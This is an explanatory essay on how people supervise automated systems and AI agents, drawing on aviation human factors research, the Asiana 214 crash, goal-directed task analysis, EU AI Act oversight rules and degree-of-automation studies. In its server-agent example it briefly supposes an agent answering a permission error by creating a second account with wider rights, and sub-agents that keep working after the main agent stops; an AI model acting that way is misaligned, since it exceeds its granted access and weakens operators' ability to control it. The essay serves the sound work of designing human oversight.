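# Keeping operators aware of what an AI system is doing and what it will do next

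## How people supervise automated systems and lose track of them

Airline pilots, ships' officers and control-room staff in chemical plants spend much of their working day watching automatic systems. They set a target, monitor the system as it works toward that target, and take over when something goes wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call this supervisory control. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the system while it runs and stepping in when needed.

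Office workers now supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings, for instance by running commands on a company's servers. The person responsible for the result has to supervise the agent much as a pilot supervises an autopilot, and most of what researchers know about how such supervision fails comes from aviation.

### What an operator has to know

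An operator's picture of what is going on is usually called situation awareness. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviews research on people who work with AI in military operations, still builds on it. Endsley distinguished three levels: perceiving what is happening (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3).

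Suppose an operator supervises an agent assigned to cut a company's storage costs. At level 1, she sees in the log that the agent is deleting a folder called "archive-2". At level 2, she understands that this folder holds the only backup of the customer database and that the agent has classified it as a duplicate. At level 3, she expects the agent to move on to "archive-3" within a minute or so and then report success. Reaching level 1 does not guarantee reaching level 2, because many people could read that log line and see nothing wrong.

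(AI safety writers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. That is a different subject.)

Critics of the concept of situation awareness say it can lead to circular reasoning. Investigators can infer from a crew's wrong action that it lost awareness, and then use the lost awareness to explain the action. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which measured awareness predicted performance, but critics reply that she counted only positive, statistically significant correlations, which largely predetermined the result. Investigators can avoid the circularity by finding out independently what the operator believed, for example through an interview or a question in the middle of a simulation.

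A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, which they use to interpret and predict its behavior. It changes slowly, with training and experience, while situation awareness changes from minute to minute. The two depend on each other. If the operator in the example knows that her agent treats any two folders with similar names as duplicates, the log line alarms her, but if she doesn't, it looks like routine tidying.

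Designers can help operators through transparency and explanations. Transparency means showing operators the system's state, reasons and expected next steps while it runs. Jessie Chen and colleagues later based a model of transparency on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. An explanation describes why a system did something or how it generally works, usually after the event. For example, a panel that reads "deleting archive-2 as a duplicate, archive-3 next" provides transparency, and could help the operator save the backup. A write-up the next morning about how the agent compares folder names is an explanation, which comes too late to save the backup but may correct the operator's mental model for next time.

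Some systems are also easier to follow than others, regardless of what the interface shows. A system has readable structure if a trained person can inspect its internal organisation and use it to predict behaviour. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a system will do or where it will fail. Consistency, which people often confuse with predictability, is how far a system does the same thing when given the same task again. An agent can make the same mistake every time, yet the mistake can still surprise people when it first occurs. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. An agent that claims 90 per cent confidence and is right nine times in ten is well calibrated, even if nobody can tell beforehand which answer will be wrong.

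### Mode confusion

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or event. For example, when caps lock is on, pressing a letter key types a capital. Someone who loses track of the mode takes an action that would be right in a different mode.

Early research on such errors dealt with word processors, which do nothing until the user presses a key. Sarter and Woods (1993) pointed out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that cockpit automation is harder to follow because it also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or when the pilot is about to put it into an unsafe configuration. An operator can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate such a system. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, their 1995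 version of the argument, describes how flexible technology places more demands on the supervisor, who has to know more about the system and also keep track of which mode it is in.

Sarter and Woods' main example is an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which is normally harmless. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before, and in that range the same input also switched on a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In this mode the engines went to idle and the programmed altitude limits did not apply. In Sarter and Woods' reconstruction, the pilot had no reason to expect a mode change, so he probably did not look for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

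To see how common such gaps were, Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated flight with many events designed to test what they knew. During an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent did not realise that the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had just followed the procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Afterwards, a few of the pilots who had not realised the autothrottle was in control could describe the active modes accurately. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but fail to use. The sample is small and the scenario concentrated on abnormal events, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary flights. The results do show that qualified pilots can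 have large gaps in their understanding for a long time without routine flights revealing them.

Sarter and Woods traced pilots' trouble following cockpit automation to faulty mental models and to displays that leave pilots to work out what the automation is doing. They report that pilots keep asking what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

### Out of the loop

An operator who is out of the loop has stopped following an automated process and is slow to detect and correct its failures. It takes no confusion about modes to get there. The automation works, nothing calls for attention, and when something finally does, the operator must first find out what has been going on. (Experimenters have measured the effect by varying how much of a task they automate.)

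In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation does not solve this problem. Designers automate because they regard people as slow and unreliable. They tend to automate the routine tasks and leave the operator the ones they could not work out how to automate, above all handling rare abnormal situations. Those situations require manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state. But people keep a manual skill by using it and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and automation takes away the chances to do both. The operator therefore has to take over while out of practice and still working out what state the process is in.

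People cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens; Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. She also noticed that operators of early automated plants had learned the work by hand before the automation arrived, which concealed the need for training. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training.

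Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment. The argument rules out automating nearly everything and relying on the operator for the rest, unless somebody also pays to keep the operator in practice. It does not show that automation makes a plant less safe overall, because a system that prevents a hundred small errors may well be worth one badly handled emergency.

### Overreliance

Overreliance is accepting a system's output, or leaving the system unwatched, when the system is in fact wrong or unsafe. An operator who leaves a sound system alone is using her time sensibly, but leaving an unsound one alone feels the same to her, and each uneventful hour gives her another reason to look elsewhere. She may also be wide awake and busy, which separates overreliance from the drowsy monitoring that Bainbridge had in mind.

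### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people aboard, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints long extracts from the full report, including the interviews and a second-by-second timeline.

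The trainee captain flying the plane was an experienced pilot but new to the 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from the seat behind. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew flew the approach by eye.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet above the proper path. To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set on the control panel. Earlier in the descent, the set altitude had been below the aircraft, so the same mode had taken it down. But the trainee had since set 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet. The automation therefore began a climb, and the thrust levers moved forward.

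About three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. This override put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so the autothrottle was on but not controlling the speed. It would stay in HOLD until one of five conditions was met, such as a pilot selecting a new mode.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
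| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Flight level change becomes active and a climb begins |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | With the autothrottle already in HOLD, the crew sets a target speed of 137 knots |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The aircraft slows to its target speed; the engines stay at idle |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | The lights beside the runway show the aircraft far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A warning chime sounds, at about the last moment for a successful climb away |
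| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed of the approach |

The display was accurate throughout the descent. At the top of each pilot's main screen, the autothrottle label changed from THR (thrust) to HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds, and HOLD stayed there until the instructor added power. The speed scale on the same screen showed the speed falling below the target. None of the three men recalled seeing the mode change. They seem not to have looked, and nothing in their interviews suggests that they misread HOLD, although it is a poor name for a mode that does not hold the speed.

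The trainee misunderstood how the 777's autothrottle worked. He told investigators he believed it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and that after an override it would resume when the pilot let go of the levers. He had been an Airbus captain, and he also expected the autothrottle to add power by itself at minimum speed, as he understood the Airbus to do. When the instructor noticed that the airspeed was 120 knots at about 200 feet, he thought the autothrottle might not be working, which suggests he had assumed until then that it was.

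Investigators put similar questions to other Asiana instructors, and some of them were also wrong or unsure, according to the extracts in Albright. One said that after an override the levers would advance again when the pilot released them. Another did not know which mode the autothrottle would be in. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana pilots in the simulator since 2006 learned only in 2012 that HOLD gives no protection against low speed. However, the news agency UPI reported in *NTSB* (2013) that two pilots from the trainee's class remembered an instructor warning them that the autothrottle would not re-engage from HOLD. If they remembered correctly, the trainee may have heard the same warning about three months before the crash.

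A habit among Asiana pilots may have helped hide the problem. On visual approaches they would turn off both flight directors, which draw guidance bars on the two pilots' screens, and then turn one back on. With the autopilot off, switching both off even for a moment made the autothrottle resume controlling speed. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's board meeting, notes that the 777 manuals did not mention this. A pilot who followed the habit would have seen automatic speed control resume and had no reason to wonder why. Both pilots on flight 214 said they had done it, but the recorder showed that the instructor's switch stayed on.

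The NTSB blamed the deactivation of speed control on the trainee's ["faulty mental model"](#) of the automation.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training among the contributing factors, but its statement of probable cause begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent. It attributes the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation. The accident therefore doesn't illustrate any one failure in isolation.

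Bainbridge's argument closely fits one part of the Asiana crash. The airline's policy called for maximum use of automation, and its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB judged that with more manual flying in training, the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the airline for more manual flying, both in training and on regular flights. A change to the aircraft that required nothing of the crew might also have worked. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* quotes Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, as saying that low-speed protection, had it been available in HOLD, would likely have added power 20 seconds before impact.

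### What an AI agent adds

The 777's autothrottle has five modes, and the ways out of HOLD fit on half a page, so a pilot can learn all of it. An operator cannot learn an AI agent this way, because developers train the underlying model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its rules, and no manual lists the conditions under which it will do one thing rather than another. Agents still have something like modes. A sentence in the instructions, or in a web page the agent has opened, can change how it handles every later request, and no label changes on any screen unless a designer has provided for it. The operator has to build a mental model from the cases she happens to have seen.

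Projection is even harder when a system's possible actions are open-ended. An autothrottle moves two levers, whereas an agent that can write and run code can do almost anything its account permits. The operator in the storage example correctly foresees more deletions, but may not foresee that the agent will respond to a permission error by creating a second account with wider rights.

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, so the same request can produce different results on Monday and Tuesday because of a note the operator never read. Sarter and Woods described a milder form of this problem in systems with several users, where each person may lose track of what the others have entered and so of what the next input will do. The National Academies make a related point about teams in which people and AI systems trade tasks as they work. Responsibilities used to be stable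 enough to be part of an operator's mental model, but in these teams the operator has to keep track of them as they change.

When an agent delegates parts of its task to other agents, the operator may see only the first agent's summary, and stopping that agent will not necessarily stop the rest. Some operations are also too fast or too heavy with data for a person to manage by hand. For these, the National Academies describe an arrangement called "on the loop", in which nobody expects the operator to step in before an error occurs. She can switch the automation off or change its behaviour, but only from outside. She therefore has to rely mostly on level 3 awareness, which means anticipating what the system will do next, because an action she first notices in the log has already happened.

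## Working out what each operator must know

An AI agent can log far more than anyone has time to read, so designers have to find out which information an operator needs before they decide what to display. Endsley's chapter *Determining SA Requirements* puts this work before any design for situation awareness. In her method, goal-directed task analysis, an analyst lists the operator's goals, the decisions needed to reach each goal, and the information each decision requires at the three levels of situation awareness.

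### Goals, decisions and information

Debra Jones and Mica Endsley describe the procedure in a chapter of Hoffman's handbook *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). The analyst starts from the operator's overall goal, which for an Army operations officer is to plan and execute the mission. She divides it into main goals, usually three to six, and then into subgoals. Physical tasks such as filling in a report do not count as goals, because tasks change with the equipment. Pilots navigate differently in an automated cockpit than in an older one, but in both they need to know where the aircraft is and how far it has strayed from its course.

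The analyst phrases each decision as a question that the operator can answer only by combining several pieces of information, such as "How would the enemy's options affect our objectives?" Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do we know enough about the enemy's options?", normally don't qualify. If a single fact answers a question, the analyst moves that question down into the list of information.

Experts often name raw data when an analyst asks what they need. A pilot may say "altitude". When the analyst asks why, the pilot explains that they compare it with the altitude air traffic control assigned and with the ground below. The altitude is level 1 and the two comparisons are level 2. Other experts start at a higher level, such as "the enemy's strength", and the analyst has to ask which facts they judge it from. The levels are not always clearly separate. For an air traffic controller, the distance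 between two aircraft is level 2 if it is the current distance and level 3 if it is projected from their paths.

The finished analysis has no timeline and no ranking of goals, because priorities change with the situation. It also leaves out how the operator gets each piece of information. Jones and Endsley tell analysts to write down what the operator would ideally know, even if no existing system can provide it.

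### Where the lists come from

Analysts begin with manuals and job descriptions, partly to learn the vocabulary. But experienced people know things that no document contains. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no take-offs until after lunch.

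Most of the content comes from interviews. Jones and Endsley recommend talking to experts one at a time, with two interviewers, for at most two hours. After the first interviews, the analyst drafts a tree of goals and shows the next expert only one part of it, since the whole tree tends to overwhelm people. In a reply to Dulude's forum thread *Goal Directed Task Analysis* (2024), Endsley explained that different experts focus on different goals, so the analyst can use the gaps in the draft to decide what to ask next. If one expert never uses an item but others do, the analyst keeps it, because that expert may never have met the situation that calls for it.

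The analyst also watches experienced operators at work or in a simulator and tries to match everything they do to an entry in the analysis. If an operator looks up something that the analysis does not contain, the analyst asks why.

Some information matters only when things go wrong, so watching ordinary shifts won't reveal it. Hoffman's handbook includes an interview called the recent case walkthrough, in which the operator recounts her latest problem and builds a timeline of it with the interviewer. They go through the timeline again, and she says what information she needed at each point and where she got it. Another set of questions covers times when she noticed something was wrong, or when she disagreed with what the equipment indicated.

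An analyst can ask similar questions when reading an accident report. On Asiana flight 214, one obvious decision was how to keep the airspeed on target down to the runway. To make it, the crew needed to know that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed, but nobody in the cockpit knew this.

The method's weakest step is turning interview notes into a tree. Dulude, a human factors specialist, started her thread because she had found no details of how analysts do this in the literature she had reviewed. Jones and Endsley say that each practitioner develops a personal style. Two analysts could probably draw different trees from the same interviews, so the last step, in which a larger group of experts checks the tree for errors and omissions, is important.

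The method depends on experts, which is a problem for a new AI agent because nobody has supervised it for long. People who have maintained servers for years can still describe the goals, which existed before the agent did. But the parts of the analysis that concern the agent itself have to rely on trial runs and near misses, since experience with an earlier version may mislead.

### A constructed example

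In this invented example, a retailer runs its online shop on 600 servers. An AI agent patches the servers, restarts services and changes access permissions. Two operators oversee the agent on each shift. The service operator is responsible for keeping the shop running, and the access operator is responsible for who can reach which data.

The agent looks like this:

- **Goal:** install every security patch within seven days of its release.
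- **Permissions:** it may restart anything except the payment system, and may grant any access short of administrator rights.
- **Tools:** a command line, the server inventory and the ticket system.
- **Memory:** a file of notes that it keeps from one session to the next.
- **Delegated tasks:** it starts sub-agents, each of which handles a batch of servers.
- **Limits:** it often fails on old database servers, and it cannot see customer traffic.

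The operators' overall goal is to keep the servers patched and the shop running without giving anyone access they should not have. The table breaks this goal down.

| Goal | Decision | Level 1: what is happening | Level 2: what it means | Level 3: what comes next | Who needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the shop running | Which restarts should wait, and for how long? | Restarts in the queue; customer traffic; which services depend on which server | What customers would lose if this server went down now | When the agent will reach the server, and how busy the shop will be then | Service operator |
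| Close security holes in time | Which servers should people patch by hand? | Patches installed, failed and skipped; age of the inventory; server types the agent often fails on | Which unpatched servers an attacker could reach | Which servers will miss the deadline at the present rate | Service operator |
| Keep access rights correct | Which permission changes should we refuse or reverse? | Changes made and requested; the agent's own permissions | Who can now reach data they do not need | What the agent or anyone else could do with the new rights, and when the rights expire | Access operator |
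| Keep the agent on its assignment | Which instructions or notes should we correct? | Goal, model version, instructions, tools and notes now in force | How these have changed the way the agent interprets its goal | Which actions are likely to follow, and which of them nobody can undo | Both |
| Be able to stop it safely | How much should we stop, and when? | Sub-agents running, with each one's task and permissions; unfinished changes | Which work would continue if only the main agent stopped | What state the servers would be in, and how soon the next irreversible step is due | Both |

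Suppose 120 servers still lack a patch, the deadline is eight hours away, and the agent patches ten servers an hour. Those are level 1 facts. At level 2, the service operator understands that 30 of the 120 are open to the internet. At level 3, she works out that 40 servers will miss the deadline. She also knows that the agent saves the servers it has already failed to patch for last, so she expects many of the 40 to be old databases. This gives her a reason to assign people to those servers, which she would not have had from a message that the agent had patched ten servers in the last hour.

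The fourth row includes the model version and the instructions because they can change without the operators doing anything. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that model updates, new tools, edited instructions and accumulated notes can all shift an agent's behaviour, and that users may not be aware of the change. Their paper is a theoretical commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens. An operator who sees familiar behaviour stop can only look for the cause if she knows what has changed.

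The operator needs to know the age of the inventory because an agent working from an old list can report that every server is patched when it has missed the ones added last week. The National Academies' list of what research on people's awareness of AI systems should consider includes the validity of the underlying data, along with the system's goals, confidence levels and projected actions.

### Starting from what the system can report

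Sorting the fields of the agent's log into the three levels is a quicker way to fill in such a table, but the result may be accurate and still leave the operators unable to decide anything. The log might contain the commands the agent ran, whether each one succeeded, how long it took, how many sub-agents are active and how much computing they have used.

The log entry "restart succeeded" means that the command finished without an error. The service operator needs to know whether customers can place orders again, but the agent cannot see customer traffic, so its log doesn't show this. An analyst who works from the log may never write down that the operator needs it. Jones and Endsley insist on the ideal list because an analyst who considers only what current technology provides never finds out what is missing.

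The display on flight 214 showed the word HOLD, one of the things the autothrottle could report. A designer who started from the decisions the pilots had to make would instead show which system, if any, was controlling the speed, and what would make the automation add power again.

Working from the log also gives operators information they don't need. The sub-agents' computing use may interest whoever pays the bill, but it wouldn't change either operator's decisions. An analyst can catch both errors by asking which decision each item could change, and what else the operator would want to know for each decision.

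If an item on the ideal list has no source, the company can build one, for instance by counting completed orders after each restart, or stop the agent from restarting that service until it has one. The agent's next actions are harder to cover. An agent can usually state a plan, but it may abandon the plan as soon as a command fails. An analyst who enters "the agent's stated plan" under level 3 has again listed what the system can report rather than what the operator must know.

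### Two operators and a shift change

When several people supervise the system, each needs a different part of the table. The National Academies use Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, which is the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. If the access operator knows about a planned restart and the service operator does not, the team lacks that awareness. Shared situation awareness is narrower and means that people have the same picture of the matters their jobs have in common.

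Bolstad, Riley and colleagues used the method in *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams* to set out the goals and information needs of several officers in a brigade. An analyst can compare such lists to see where roles overlap. The two server operators' roles overlap in the last two rows of the table. Both need to know what the agent is working toward and how to stop it, and they must agree on who may give it new instructions.

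Some facts concern both operators but mean different things to them. If the agent removes a program's right to read the customer database, the access operator sees an improvement, because one fewer program can read personal data, but for the service operator it could mean that the order page fails at the next restart. Giving both of them the same log does not solve this, because the access operator will see a routine entry and have no reason to mention it. She has to know enough about her colleague's job to recognise what he would want to hear. The National Academies give a similar example, in which the same weather affects flight paths for one role and supply vehicles for another, and suggest displays that let each role see what information means for the others.

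Operators can lose information at a shift change. Suppose that at 2 p.m. the service operator tells the agent to leave the twelve checkout servers alone until a sale ends that evening. The agent saves the note "Do not touch checkout servers," which doesn't mention the sale. Her replacement arrives at 4 p.m. without being told the reason for the instruction, and finds nothing unusual in the patch counts. The note stays in force after the sale ends, and a week later the twelve servers are still unpatched.

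*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose memory carries over from one watch to the next. In one scenario, an agent maintains the picture of sea traffic for a group of ships, and each new watch starts from that picture. This saves time, but the new watch also inherits the agent's version of events. If the agent dropped a doubtful radar contact three hours ago, the officers coming on duty may never learn that there was any doubt.

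In the server example, the outgoing operators would have to pass on at least the following:

- instructions they gave the agent, with the reason for each and the time it should end
- notes the agent has added to its memory
- sub-agents still at work and changes still unfinished
- temporary permissions and when they expire
- what they expect the agent to do in the next few hours, and anything about its behaviour that puzzled them

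The agent could supply most of the first four items from its own records, but not the reasons. Only the outgoing operators can supply the last item, which gives the incoming operators something to compare the agent's behaviour with.

### Whether the operator can use what she knows

An operator may have every item in the table and still be unable to supervise the agent. According to Richard and colleagues, who worked in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, she also needs situation awareness, meaning a usable mental model of the system's current state, its likely next actions and the limits of its performance. She must also have the authority to intervene, enough time to act before harm occurs, and a manageable number of systems to supervise. Agents make each of these conditions harder to meet.

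Methods for explaining a trained model's behaviour often give only a partial account of how it works, so the operator starts with an incomplete mental model. Because the agent's memory can also change its behaviour, Richard and colleagues conclude that her mental model needs continuous updating and that one-time training is not enough.

**Authority.** The paper discusses authority only briefly, noting that what an agent may do often remains unclear when people give it only a high-level goal. The server agent's goal of patching within seven days doesn't specify whether it may restart the order page at noon. An operator who stops the restart cannot tell whether she is correcting a mistake or overruling a decision that management left to the agent.

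**Time to act.** In studies of remote supervision, the time people have to take over is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well they do it, and it often matters more than experience. Agents that delegate to other agents work faster, which leaves operators less time. If the server agent grants a sub-agent access to a database, the sub-agent may use the database before the access operator has read the entry.

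**Manageable load.** People oversee less well when they monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that keeps proposing new assignments for military units. Officers must review proposals as fast as the system produces them, so they have less time for each one as the fighting intensifies. A rising approval rate could then mean either that the system has improved or that officers have stopped reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues suggest that the military record which proposals officers reject and why.

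These conditions come largely from older research on automation. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the strains from the properties of agents and did not test them. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that agents weaken, one of which is that a human operator can effectively control the system. They examined which methods might help with the other seven. They did not assess solutions for supervision, because evidence about it requires studies of people, and because operators can judge how much to rely on a system only after someone has established how well it performs. The paper therefore gives designers a checklist but no thresholds, such as how many seconds an operator needs or how many agents one operator can watch.

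### What EU law requires operators to understand

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

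The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must be able to override the output and to stop the system in a safe state.

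Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, the EU postponed the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponements to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also explains that, under a separate duty, companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough.

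Many agents that maintain servers will probably fall outside both articles. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component, but the preamble says this category should not include systems intended solely for automation or service efficiency.

For the systems it does cover, Article 14 sets no standard for proper understanding, and it qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not mention what the system will do next. A person can notice unexpected performance only if she expected something else, so the duty to monitor arguably implies some level 3 awareness. However, a provider could read the duty more narrowly. The stop button must leave the system in a safe state, but the article sets no minimum warning before the operator needs to press it. It also does not address how many systems one person may oversee or what one shift must tell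 the next.

The article's division of work also makes a goal-directed task analysis difficult. The provider must identify the oversight measures before selling the system, but the decisions in the server table depend on which services the retailer runs, when its customers shop and how it divides responsibility between two people on a shift. A provider that has never interviewed the retailer's operators can describe the agent's tools and known limits but would have to guess at most of the rest.

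## Deciding what the system does alone and how many systems one person supervises

The information an operator needs depends on how much the system decides without her. An operator who approves every action has to understand each one before it happens, while one who reads a weekly report has to know what the report leaves out. How much the system decides alone also limits how many systems one operator can supervise at once.

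### Four ways to divide the work

An AI agent might handle a company's supplier invoices, with an accounts clerk as its operator. The company can let the agent advise her, act after she approves, act unless she objects, or act alone and report afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What the clerk still practises | What the clerk sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | Recommends paying or querying an invoice | Deciding, and making the payment herself | Every invoice she pays, with the agent's recommendation |
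| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment and waits | Deciding, if she reads the invoice before she approves | Every proposed payment, but the invoice only if she opens it |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the payment and makes it an hour later | Spotting payments that look wrong | Announcements that arrive while she is at her desk |
| Acts alone and reports | Pays, and sends a summary each week | Reading summaries and correcting mistakes afterwards | Totals, and whatever the agent chooses to mention |

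If the clerk is at lunch, an agent that needs her approval waits, while an agent that gives her an hour to veto a payment pays the invoice when the hour is up. Both arrangements let her stop any payment, but a veto depends on her attention during that hour, and it is useless for an action that takes effect at once.

An agent that only advises leaves the most to the operator, but it still influences her through what it omits. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network. According to Richard and colleagues, its agents will scan defence intelligence and present commanders with options. If an agent drops one of four options, the commander chooses among the other three without considering it.

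A company can also mix the arrangements. It could let the invoice agent pay regular bills under 500 euros alone but require approval whenever a supplier's bank details change, because a fraudster would try to change those details.

In human factors research, a system's degree of automation is how much of the work it takes over. Researchers divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when automation reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. An agent that tells a clerk "this invoice is 40 euros above the order" has stopped at analysis. If it also recommends "do not pay", it has started on the third stage, choosing an action, even though the clerk still makes the decision.

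### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and people who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from active to passive processing. Someone following a route she was given doesn't need to notice as much about where she is as someone working out the route herself.

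*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) used a flight simulation in which a computer located and identified targets. Pilots responded faster in monitoring when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. Its main result was that the more a system does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

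To compare such different experiments, the 2014 meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each one from least to most automated, ranked people's results in those conditions, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
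| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber in which the correlation for awareness was +0.60, meaning that more automation went with better awareness. Of the eleven experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The average only just passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.049). The benefit while the automation works is much better established than the loss of awareness.

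The harm seems to depend on which stage the automation reaches. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also chose an action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in these six, compared with −0.34 overall. The meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure matters. However, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so one more study could change the −0.90 a lot.

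If the finding holds, it is a problem for companies that rely on human approval. When an agent prepares a payment for a clerk to approve, she has the final say, but the agent has already chosen the action, and making that choice seems to be what keeps people ready to take over. The company could have the agent report only the mismatch between invoice and order and let the clerk decide what to do, but this would take more time on every ordinary invoice.

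### The objection from nuclear control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and the tasks were mostly simple. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear plant crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised aid that did more of the work in some conditions than in others. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

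Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test their prediction, which was about what happens when the aid stops or gives wrong instructions. In the experiment, a valve in the simulated plant failed while the aid kept working correctly. An aid that works correctly and helps with plant faults could well make crews better at handling them.

They also objected to how the study measured awareness. Operators judged how important various plant readings were, but a well-trained operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment might have missed a real difference in how they handled failures. The crews' ratings of their own experience of being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight because they had found no matching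 change in performance.

The reply is convincing about what failed in the simulator. On Asiana flight 214, the engines worked, and the automation itself surprised the crew. An operator of an AI agent also has to cope with an agent that has misunderstood its task. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that heavy automation need not make professionals worse at handling faults outside the automation, which is reassuring for control rooms, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would handle a faulty agent.

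The reply does not make up for the lack of professionals in the older experiments, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning went further, arguing that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform with them. If they are right, a company can't choose how much to automate from a table of correlations and has to test its own arrangement with its own staff.

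### Reliable systems get less attention

Endsley has argued that as automation becomes more reliable, people watch it less closely and are less prepared when it fails. In *Comments on AI Framework*, Endsley (2022) told the US standards agency NIST that AI, like older automation, can put people out of the loop.

A more reliable system can be safer even when people check it less carefully. Suppose one invoice agent makes a serious mistake in every 50 payments, and the clerk, who has learned to distrust it, catches 80 per cent of its mistakes. Four bad payments in every thousand get through. A better agent makes one serious mistake in every thousand payments. The clerk has stopped looking closely and catches only 10 per cent of its mistakes, but just under one bad payment in a thousand gets through.

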